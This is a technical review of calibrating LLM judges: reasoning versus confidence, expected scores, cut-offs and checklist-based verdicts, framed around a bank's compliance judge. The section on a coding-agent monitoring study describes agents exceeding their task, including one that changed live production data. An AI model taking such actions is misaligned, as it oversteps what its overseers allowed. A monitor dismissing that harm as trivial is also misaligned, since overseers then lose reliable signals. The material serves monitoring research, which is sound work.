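The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the violation probability. For one safe prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all false alarms, the probability climbed steadily during reasoning. Part of this climb comes from selection, because the averages include only cases that ended as false alarms, and any that started below 50% must have risen. Reasoning also corrected many false alarms. Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples without reasoning, but cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones when it reasoned first, leaving 453. How well a strict cut-off works still depends on how high the remaining false alarms score.

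The much-quoted drop in recall from 40.0% to 13.8% is not typical. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model had a recall of 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. Most of the gap appeared after training on a safety dataset that includes written reasoning. The other judges in the table had no such training, and their recall fell by about 2 to 18 points with reasoning.

CovidQA, a hallucination dataset, was a clear exception. Reasoning raised the recall of the model QwQ-32B there from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning and an ordinary cut-off, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers, so there were few overconfident false alarms to limit its recall. This suggests that the bank should check how often reasoning leads its judge to flag compliant replies. If that happens less often than the false alarm limit allows, polarised scores may do little harm.

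Averaging the scores with and without reasoning works because the score without reasoning can separate cases that all score near the maximum after reasoning. If two replies both get 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.3 and 0.8 without it, their averages are about 0.65 and 0.90. On CovidQA, averaging raised recall to 79.2%, above either score alone. In the safety table, averaging helped three of the five judges slightly and left the other two below their recall without reasoning. The extra verdict without reasoning takes only a few tokens.

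Chegini and colleagues also told the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it was sure to at least a set percentage. On real user prompts from ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Overall, judging without reasoning still did better at the 1% limit.

### Scores on a scale

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that when judges scored answers from 1 to 9, a brief explanation before the score similarly narrowed the spread of probability over the possible scores. With scores rescaled to 0–1, GPT-4o's standard deviation when scoring single answers on RewardBench was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it.

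The researchers checked whether the judge gave a higher score to the answer that people preferred. When they used the average of the judge's score distribution instead of its most likely score, judging without first writing an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 combinations of judge, scoring format and dataset. For Llama 8B scoring single answers on RewardBench, accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. GPT-4o was only 0.6 points more accurate without an explanation.

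The result mostly reversed when the judge had to name the better answer instead of scoring the two. The accuracy of Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model made for judging, fell from 69.7% to 48.8% when it gave no explanation, which is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost from the scores. A rule with several exceptions might be similarly hard for the bank's judge.

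### Written confidence improves

Reasoning had the opposite effect on written confidence. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same prompt, then measured recall at a 1% false-alarm rate with each signal.

| Signal | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

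Even with reasoning, written confidence had zero recall on four of the nine test sets, probably because the written numbers clustered.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's written confidence was better calibrated on every measure. On trivia questions, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, although both were right about 72% of the time. The ordinary version put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%.

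The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so this compares short reasoning with long, exploratory reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration got worse when they removed the parts of the chain that explored alternatives or backtracked. That may explain why the two signals respond differently. A chain that considers and rejects another answer contains reasons for doubt, which the model can take into account when it writes a confidence, while the verdict word only has to match the conclusion.

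### More reasoning

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 on question answering. The models' written confidence became more inflated as reasoning effort rose from low to high, especially for wrong answers. Having a model look for flaws in a finished chain of reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

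Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, varied the reasoning budget of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to guess the confidence that climate scientists had assigned to statements in reports by the UN's climate panel. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Longer reasoning also pushed the model to overestimate the scientists' confidence more, by 21.3% at 384 tokens compared with 6% without reasoning. The model was guessing other people's confidence rather than its own chance of being right, so this isn't calibration in the usual sense, but the task is a little like guessing how a compliance department would rate a reply.

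*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, by Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), also claims that reasoning can cause overconfidence, but its figures can't be right. It reports an ECE of 0.044 for a model whose average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.49, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

Welch and colleagues found that longer chains of reasoning went with lower confidence, probably because models write more about harder questions, so a long chain is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that when token confidence is used to filter chains, much of what it measures is their length. A bank might therefore find chain length somewhat useful as a warning sign, even if raising the reasoning budget for every reply would make the judge overconfident.

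### Stronger judges

Most of these studies used small or older models. Apollo Research's more recent *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 judges rate the severity of failures in the same coding sessions with their built-in thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the small judges' rank correlation with the reference ratings by 0.06 to 0.09. The change was close to zero for the strongest judges, and the clearest gain among them was only 0.012, for Claude Opus 4.8.

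The test measured what hidden thinking adds to visible reasoning, because both conditions required a detailed written rationale and the judges typically settled on a score 60% to 80% of the way through their output. It therefore doesn't show that strong judges don't need to reason. The reference ratings came from a group of models, so a higher correlation means closer agreement with those models.

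Apollo Research also found that the strongest judges gave stable scores and gained little from repeated runs. For such a judge, all ten chains about the index fund sentence might reach the same verdict, and the average would be as extreme as a single reading even if compliance officers were split three to two.

### Why the results differ

The choice of confidence signal explains a good part of the conflict between the findings of Yoon and colleagues and those of Chegini and colleagues, so both can be right. Chegini and colleagues kept the model, the cases and the measure the same, and found that reasoning lowered recall with token probabilities but raised it with written confidence.

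The choice of measure also matters, because the ECE, Brier score and AUROC that Yoon and colleagues used can all improve while the few highest-scoring false alarms get worse. Studies also define judging without reasoning differently. Chegini and colleagues counted a bare verdict, Yoon and colleagues a short chain of thought, and Apollo Research a full rationale.

The task probably matters too, although no study has isolated its effect. Longer reasoning may help a model recall or check the answer to a trivia question. But if the bank's rule doesn't settle whether a sentence breaks it, there is no correct answer to find, and more reasoning may just produce an argument for one verdict.

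The findings of Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues still conflict, since both measured written confidence on factual questions. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of reasoning models. Calibration could improve as a model begins to explore a question and then worsen as it continues, but nobody has tested the same models across the whole range of reasoning effort.

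If the bank's vendor provides only written confidence, the judge should reason before giving its verdict. If token probabilities are available and the false alarm limit is strict, the bank should score its labelled replies with reasoning, without reasoning, and with the average of the two scores, then compare recall at that limit. For replies where the scores with and without reasoning disagree, it could also average the scores from several reasoning chains, which would take less compute than running every reply ten times.

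### Showing the judge the generator's reasoning

If the bank's assistant also reasons before it replies, the bank could show that reasoning to the judge, which is different from letting the judge itself reason. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked judges whether answers were correct, first showing only the answer and then adding the generator's chain of reasoning. The judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the study measured their accuracy but not their confidence.

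Weak judges tended to accept more answers when they also saw the reasoning. On one set of factual questions, where only 23.2% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter with the reasoning, accepting 18.8% instead of 43.0%. Its verdicts were right more often (84.0% against 75.8%), but it wrongly rejected nearly half of the correct answers (10.2% of the whole set). When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning.

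The assistant's reasoning about the index fund sentence might include the claim that the customer had asked only for an example. That claim could give the judge a fact it needs, or it could be wrong and make a violation look harmless. Tu and colleagues' results suggest that a judge, especially a weak one, may accept it either way. The bank would do better to give the judge the customer's earlier messages than the assistant's account of them.

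## Comparisons of graded ratings, average scores and cut-offs

A judge that must answer "violation" or "compliant" can't mark a case as borderline, so many operators ask for a grade instead. The bank could have its judge score each reply from 1 (clearly compliant) to 5 (clear violation), and the index fund sentence might get a 3. The bank still has to let the sentence through, flag it or send it to an officer, so it needs a cut-off on the scale and has to decide which number to compare with that cut-off.

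### The expected score

Just before the judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. The bank can use the most likely score, called the mode. It can also average all five scores, weighting each by its probability, which gives the expected score or mean:

$$E = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s)$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to scores of 2, 3 and 4 for the index fund sentence. The mode is 3 and the expected score is 3.3. If it assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the same scores for another reply, the mode is still 3 but the expected score is 2.7.

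As with verdict words, the bank first has to rescale the probabilities of the allowed answers so that they sum to 1. If the judge puts 0.5 on 4, 0.3 on 5 and 0.2 on words that aren't scores, the raw weighted sum is 3.5, which is lower than either score. Dividing by 0.8, the total probability on the two scores, gives the correct average of about 4.4.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of the method in *G-Eval*, a system for grading generated text such as summaries. The model writes evaluation steps from a description of the task and its criteria, then fills in a form with a score. The system multiplies each possible score by the probability the model gives it and adds the results. Its scores matched human ratings more closely than earlier automatic measures did, though the researchers warned that such judges may favour text written by language models. *Semantic Containment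 as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the method to a GPT-4o judge that rates answers from 0 to 100, so a 60% probability on 30 and 40% on 40 give a score of 34.

### Why the mean usually beats the mode

Wang and colleagues also compared these two numbers in their study of score distributions. The mean was better at picking the answer people preferred in 92 of 120 comparisons. They counted a tie as half right, and ties explain most of the difference. The table covers judges that scored each answer in the RewardBench pairs from 1 to 9 without first explaining their reasoning.

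| Judge | Pairs tied on the mode | Mean's accuracy on those pairs | Gain this would produce | Actual gain from using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 72% | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Llama 8B | 35% | 69% | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |

On the pairs without a tie, the mean and the mode were within 0.2 points of each other, so the mean is hardly any better at choosing between answers with different modes. Its advantage is that it can rank answers with the same mode. Using the mean, the bank could send an officer the replies at 3.3 and leave those at 2.7. Using the mode, it would have to treat both as 3s.

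A finer scale doesn't reduce ties when the mode is used as the score. When Wang and colleagues moved from a 9-point scale to a 99-point one, the share of pairs that GPT-4o tied on the mode rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The model assigns more probability to round numbers. In a related test with explanations before the scores, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring number only 0.002. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole score worked much better on the 99-point scale, with ties on only 3% of pairs.

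Reasoning before the score narrows the spread of probabilities, as the previous section described, and that leaves the mean with less to add.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

A judge can score reply A higher than reply B and then prefer B when it sees the two together. To reduce such conflicts, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks for scores on a 100-point scale, takes the expected score and converts it back to five points. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%.

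Most of that improvement comes from averaging, since a G-Eval-style sum without the rescaling of probabilities already lowered the figure to 15.8%. Ties also affect the figure, because the measure counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one reply in a direct comparison. In a separate breakdown, the finer scale reduced conflicts for GPT-4o but slightly increased them for the large Llama judge.

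The more consistent scores were not clearly more accurate. TrustJudge's five-point score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-reviewed reference in 51.8% of cases for the large Llama judge and 45.4% for the smallest one. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, so the bank shouldn't expect more consistent scores alone to reduce wrong verdicts.

### No best scale

If averaging helps, the bank still has to decide whether to use a five-point scale or a different one. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five rating scales, running from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100, on tasks such as grading summaries, dialogue and translations. Each scale was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of dataset and model. The mean beat the mode in most runs.

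The researchers then checked whether an operator could find the right scale in advance. For 24 combinations, they picked the scale and scoring method using one set of labelled cases. They then measured the result on another set with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and people put the cases in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| How the scale was chosen | Average rank correlation |
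|---|---|
| Always 1 to 5, with the mean | 0.149 |
| Always 1 to 10, with the mean | 0.181 |
| Best on the labelled cases set aside for choosing | 0.187 |
| Best on the test cases, with hindsight | 0.257 |

Using labelled cases to choose a rating scale was barely better than always using 1 to 10. The correlations were all low and the judges were small models, so this is weak evidence about how a frontier model would apply the bank's rule. Still, it suggests that the bank should try two or three scales on its own replies and not spend long looking for the perfect one.

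*JudgeMoE* combines six small judges. It learns from labelled cases how much weight to give each judge on each kind of input, then merges their probability distributions before computing an expected score. Its average rank correlation on ten test settings was 0.383, against 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge in each setting. But a much larger single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did better in three of the four settings where the researchers compared them, so an operator who can afford a stronger judge should probably try that first.

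### The same average with a different chance of violation

Suppose the bank treats a score of 4 or 5 as a violation. The judge puts all its probability on 3 for one reply and splits it evenly between 1 and 5 for another. Both replies have an expected score of 3, but the probability of a score of 4 or more is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With the bank's costs and no officers available, the cut-off was a violation probability of 0.1, so if the bank took these probabilities at face value, it would let the first reply through and flag the second.

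Converting the average to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a probability of violation. The formula (E − 1)/4 gives 0.5 for both replies. The expected score equals the judge's violation probability only on a two-point scale, with 0 for compliant and 1 for violation. *JudgeMoE* proves that the average loses nothing when there are two possible scores but generally loses information when there are three or more. *TrustJudge* has a theorem that the average preserves information that the mode discards, but the proof covers only distributions that divide their weight between the same two scores, so it doesn't apply to the two replies above.

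Reducing a judge's score distribution to its average loses some useful information. *JudgeMoE* reports a rank correlation of 0.310 for a combining model given only the expected scores of six judges. Adding each judge's most likely score raised the correlation to 0.367, and using summaries of the full distributions raised it to 0.378. A bank that can't store whole distributions could therefore keep both the expected score and the most likely score.

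The probability of a 4 or 5 is closer to what the bank needs, but it is only the probability that the judge will write one of those digits. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 may be certain that the reply is borderline. If officers find a violation in half of such replies, the true rate is 0.5, but the judge's probability of a 4 or 5 is 0.

### From a score to a cut-off

To find out what a score means, the bank has to compare it with labels. It can fit the same kind of recalibration map as for a two-verdict judge, with the expected score as the input:

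$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(aE + b)$$

If the fit on the bank's labelled replies gives a = 1.5 and b = −5.5, the index fund sentence, with a score of 3.3, has a violation probability of 0.37. The bank's review band of 0.056 to 0.5 corresponds to expected scores between about 1.8 and 3.7. An officer should therefore read a reply that scores 2, even though the judge's rating means fairly safe, because about 8% of such replies are violations.

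This map gives the two replies with an average score of 3 the same probability, 0.27. The bank can distinguish them by adding the probability of a 4 or 5 as a second input, but it must then estimate another number. The second input is more useful the more often the judge splits its probability between the ends of the scale. Such splits are probably rare when the judge reasons first, since a single chain of reasoning tends to end at one score.

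The bank could also skip the map and choose the cut-off with the lowest total cost on its labelled replies. Either way, it should measure the result on other labelled replies. If it tries forty cut-offs on the same hundred replies, the best result will be partly due to chance. The same applies to every other choice it makes by comparing results, including the scale, the prompt and the decision to use the mean. In the table of scales above, picking each scale on the test cases would have given a correlation of 0.257, while picking it without them gave 0.187.

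### Sixteen judges on one severity scale

Apollo Research's study of coding agents shows how much a graded score depends on the judge. The researchers started with real sessions in which an AI agent wrote code. They then had a language model insert a failure into each session, such as an exposed password, an ignored instruction or an unauthorised deletion. Sixteen models scored 2,904 of these sessions for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Each judge saw the whole session and a rubric for one type of failure, but was not told what had been inserted or where.

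The researchers used Spearman's correlation to measure how well each judge ranked the sessions. They also calculated each judge's average error against a reference score, because sending an alert for every score above 8 requires accurate scores as well as a correct ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 0.90 points.

Judges differed in severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models low ones. Apollo Research describes two incidents in detail. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design.

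| Judge | Production pipeline (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Across the judges the researchers quote, scores ran from 2 to 7 for the first incident and from 1 to 8 for the second. An alert cut-off of 7 would catch the production incident with GPT-5.4 but miss it with Opus 4.8. Opus still ranked the two incidents correctly, and a cut-off of 4 or 5 would separate them. No cut-off can do that for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which gave both incidents the same score. Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the agent had exceeded its task, but it treated the harm as trivial because the fix was correct and the system was internal. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

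Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model several times. Averaging repeated runs cancels random variation but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient. Two cheap models together often beat one run of an expensive one. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. These gains are modest, and they are upper limits because the researchers chose the best combinations on the same sessions they used to measure them.

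All the best combinations mixed model families. Errors on individual sessions had a correlation of up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. A formula in *JudgeMoE* shows what this costs. If m judges have equally large random errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, averaging leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

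$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}$$

When two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.78, averaging their scores removes only 11% of the error variance, compared with half if the errors were independent. Using judges from different model families does not guarantee independent errors. The six small judges in *JudgeMoE* came from four developers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.78.

The reference scores came from a group of models that had details of the inserted failure and scored each session, then reviewed and corrected the scores. Apollo Research adjusted this pipeline until it agreed with staff in 99 of 100 cases that they checked by hand. This gives some reassurance about gross errors, but not about biases that the judges share with the pipeline. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any judge agreed with the reference. This could mean that they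 share a bias, or that they are both right where the reference is wrong, and only labels from people could settle it. But the differences between judges don't depend on the reference, so an alert at 7 would select different sessions for different judges whichever scores were correct.

### One judge, one prompt and one rubric

A cut-off on a grade, like a threshold on a probability, therefore applies only to one judge and one prompt. *JudgeMoE* reports a small test, with two judges and three datasets, in which a rubric-style prompt lowered the average rank correlation from 0.323 to 0.228, so the wording changed even the order of the cases.

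The way a score is calculated can change whether a reply is flagged. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 5 and 0.4 to a score of 3, the mode is 5 and the mean is 4.2, so a cut-off of 4.5 flags the reply if the mode is used but clears it if the mean is used. The conversion formula printed in *TrustJudge* multiplies a 100-point score by the ratio of the two ranges, which turns a score of 100 into about 4 instead of 5. This is harmless if the scores are only used to rank replies, but with a cut-off of 4.5 taken from an ordinary five-point scale, the judge would never flag anything.

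The rubric determines what a score measures. In Apollo Research's study, a single judge's average error varied by up to 0.9 points between types of failure, although the rubrics were meant to make scores comparable. The bank's scale grades how clearly a reply breaks the rule, whereas Apollo Research's severity scale grades how much harm results. The reply "put £10 in fund X" would clearly break the bank's rule but might do very little harm, so it would deserve a 5 on the bank's scale and perhaps a 2 on the severity scale.

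## Experiments that split a rule into yes-or-no questions

A grade of 3 for the index fund sentence doesn't tell the bank why the judge is unsure. The bank could instead ask several narrow questions about each reply and work out the verdict from the answers. Suppose it decides that a reply breaks the rule if it names a specific product and either tells the customer to buy it or presents it as suitable for that customer, unless the customer asked only for an example:

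$$\text{violation} = \text{named AND (told to buy OR presented as suitable) AND NOT asked for an example}$$

For the index fund sentence, the judge might give these probabilities.

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Does the reply name a specific product? | 0.98 |
| Does it tell the customer to buy the product? | 0.05 |
| Does it present the product as suitable for this customer? | 0.60 |
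| Did the customer ask only for an example? | 0.10 |

If the answers are independent, the probability of a yes to at least one of the two middle questions is 1 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.62. The violation probability is then 0.98 × 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.55. Most of the doubt comes from the question of whether "many people your age" presents the fund as suitable for this customer.

If the answers are related, the same four probabilities allow a violation probability anywhere from 0.48 to 0.65. The bank's review band ends at 0.5, so the probabilities alone don't settle whether to flag the reply or send it to an officer. (Courts face a similar puzzle when a claimant has to prove several elements of a claim.)

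The last question depends on earlier messages, which the judge may not have. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that turns customer-service policies into yes-or-no questions and checks an agent's actions against them. The most important instruction for writing the questions was not to treat a condition as false just because nobody had discussed it. The bank's judge likewise needs a way to answer "unknown", because answering "no" would treat a missing message as proof that the customer never asked for an example.

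### How errors add up

The bank's formula flags a violation only when several conditions are all true, so mistakes on single questions mostly cause missed violations. If a violation depends on three answers, and the judge gets each right 95% of the time with independent errors, it catches 0.95³ ≈ 86% of violations.

Many checklists work the other way round. They list requirements, and a reply that fails any one of them counts as a violation, so mistakes cause false alarms. With twelve checks that each pass 95% of compliant replies, the share that passes all of them is

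$$0.95^{12} = 0.54$$

The bank would block 46% of its harmless replies, even though each check looks acceptable on its own. To keep the overall false alarm rate to 1%, each check could wrongly fail only about one in 1,200 compliant replies.

These figures change if the checks tend to fail on the same replies. In every row below, each check still passes 95% of compliant replies.

| Where the errors fall | Compliant replies that pass all twelve checks |
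|---|---|
| Never on the same reply | 40% |
| Independently | 54% |
| Mostly on a difficult tenth of replies | 80% |
| Always on the same replies | 95% |

In the third row, each check wrongly fails 41% of the difficult replies and 1% of the rest. Shared errors therefore reduce false alarms, but they make extra checks less useful for catching violations, because wording that misleads the judge on one question often misleads it on the others.

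When one judge answers every question, its errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation between twelve judges' scores for different qualities of an essay that a statistical model of the scores left unexplained. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Giving each question to a different judge may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

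### Hand-written and generated checks

The content of the checks can matter far more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented twelve cloud computing systems with known security problems and prepared 72 reports about them, 24 correct and 48 with a planted flaw. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check. The researchers wrote six checks per system and had Claude Opus 5.5 write another twelve.

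With three Claude models as judges, the hand-written checks passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports. The generated checks passed 0 to 4.2%, or at most one in 24. Both lists caught every flawed report when Claude Sonnet was the judge. Nearly all the generated checks that failed a correct report required something the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

Adding good checks did no harm. As the hand-written list grew from two checks to six, the share of flawed reports it caught rose from 52% to 100%, while the share of correct reports it passed stayed at 95.8%.

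Across twelve versions of the checklists, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate for correct reports to within two points. This is weaker evidence that the errors are independent than it seems, because the researchers multiplied the rates separately for each system, and each system had only three correct reports in this part of the study. If a check fails all three, the product and the actual pass rate are both zero, regardless of how the other errors are related.

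The rule for combining answers also had a large effect. When the researchers let a report pass despite one "no", the share of correct reports that passed a generated checklist rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. But the bank couldn't use this rule if a single "no" could mean a serious violation.

The researchers then tried general checks on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. The last column applies the bank's costs of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, assuming 10% of cases are unfaithful.

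| Method | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 0.28 |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 0.27 |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 0.43 |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 0.57 |

The longer lists forbade mild inferences that the human annotators had accepted. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of the faithful texts passed, probably because one borderline point no longer decided the outcome.

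Revising a bad checklist using labelled examples improved it, but asking a model to review another checklist without them made it worse. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised a generated list's pass rate from 5.6% to more than 80% without losing any catches. Four rounds of unlabelled review by Opus lowered the hand-written list's pass rate from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mainly because Opus added requirements.

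Asgari and colleagues looked for the checks responsible for false alarms by dividing each false alarm equally among the checks that failed the report. If two of the bank's checks wrongly fail the same reply, each is assigned half of that false alarm. A few questions may account for much of the total. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), five of 130 checklist lines produced 25 of a judge's 85 errors.

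The large difference between the two lists is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison favoured the hand-written list because the people who wrote it knew which flaws they had planted. All the judges were Claude models, so the finding that the choice of judge hardly mattered may not hold for other developers' models.

### How reliably judges answer a single question

A good check is useful only if the judge answers it correctly. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 single checks with human labels. Some apply to research reports of about 7,000 tokens and others to coding-agent logs that average 49,000 tokens. The researchers scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied checks and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones.

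Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding logs, at 89.4%. If a judge were that accurate on satisfied checks and its errors were independent, only 52% of fully compliant reports and 26% of fully compliant logs would pass all twelve checks.

Balanced accuracy can hide a large gap between a judge's two error rates. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* marked 10.4% of missing elements as present, but only 0.1% of present elements as missing. With twelve independent checks, it would still pass 98.8% of compliant answers. The question bank therefore needs both error rates for every question.

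Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or they added requirements that the check didn't contain. For the bank's suitability question, a judge might accept any mention of age as enough, or it might insist on the word "suitable".

The bank can save money by asking all its questions in one call, but this can lower accuracy. On the coding logs, every model in a smaller test did worse with four or five checks per call, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and mixed. In the security study, putting the same check in a longer or shorter list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers, and rerunning the same list changed about as many. One call is probably fine for the bank's short replies, but long conversations might need separate calls.

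RuVerBench probably makes the task look easier than it would be for the bank. Two groups of annotators initially agreed on 90.4% of the labels, but the researchers had already removed checks that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several conditions. They might also have removed a question like the one about suitability.

### Combining the answers

CheckEval, a 2025 method for grading text, scores a text by the share of questions answered yes. That can't work for the bank's four questions. A reply that names a fund and presents it as suitable is a violation, and one that names a fund because the customer asked for an example is compliant, but both get two yes answers.

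*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compared CheckEval with a program that combines answers using ordinary code, including conditions and counts. In one task, the judge decided whether a support agent had escalated a conversation exactly when the customer had raised the same unresolved request three times. With a small model answering the questions, CheckEval was right 58% of the time and the program 82%. On a second task, checking plans in long agent logs, the figures were 54% and 87%.

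Splitting the rule into questions is less necessary for strong models. With the whole policy and a high reasoning budget, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the small model's program on all four tasks in the study. But its verdicts were less stable. On one task, GPT-5.5 gave different answers across five runs in 37% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for two open models running the program.

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested a similar approach on real company rules. They turned 95 guidelines for confidentiality agreements into true-or-false questions joined by logical formulas, then applied them to five contracts. The company's legal staff had checked the reference answers. Averaged over the contracts, 68% of the system's flags were correct, and it caught 81% of violations. When the same model read the guideline and gave a verdict directly, 31% of its flags were correct, and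 it caught 68% of violations.

Part of the gain came from clearer rules. Adding the rewritten rule to an ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, and the full system reached 93.4%. A bank could get some of the benefit of a checklist just by rewriting its policy.

An operator that can't write a formula for combining the answers can learn one from labelled cases. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, started from CheckEval's questions about news summaries and had Claude Opus 4.8 expand them to 16 to 24 questions for each quality, such as coherence. A judge answered the questions, and a set of decision trees learned to predict the average human rating from the answers. The trees' predictions were closer to the human ratings than either CheckEval's share of yes answers or a score the judge gave directly. For coherence, the share of yes answers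 was worse than the direct score.

Agreement among four judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the measure doesn't correct for chance, and a model that predicts ratings near the average will make any two judges look more alike.

The system can report either a calibrated probability, using a method such as Platt scaling, or a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. Nguyen and Ghose tested only the ranges. These contained the human rating close to 90% of the time on summaries set aside for testing, and they widened when the researchers randomly reversed some answers. The test used a single dataset and ratings from 1 to 5, so it provides little evidence about whether a violation probability from such a system would be calibrated. Results are easier to trace because a standard technique shows how much each answer raised or lowered the prediction.

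The bank could train the same kind of model on its officers' verdicts. It would also need a probability for each answer, because a plain yes for suitability doesn't show whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.99. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives some evidence that a model can supply reliable probabilities. JEV, the cheap judge from the earlier test of handing cases to GPT-6, gave well-calibrated ones on two sets of yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for health advice.

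### Confidence from the judge's own checks

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, use the answers to estimate whether the final verdict is right. Their judge lists the claims in a text, checks each against a source document and gives a verdict, all in one response. VERDI then computes three signals from that response:

- the share of the judge's steps whose conclusions agree with its verdict
- the share of claims on the majority side, so that an even split gives 0.5
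- the share of quoted text that really appears in the source

A logistic regression combines these with simple features such as the length of the response and how often words like "however" appear. It needs labelled verdicts for training but no further calls to the judge.

The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Judge | News summaries, token probability | News summaries, VERDI | Wikipedia claims, token probability | Wikipedia claims, VERDI |
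|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | unavailable | 0.755 | unavailable | 0.662 |
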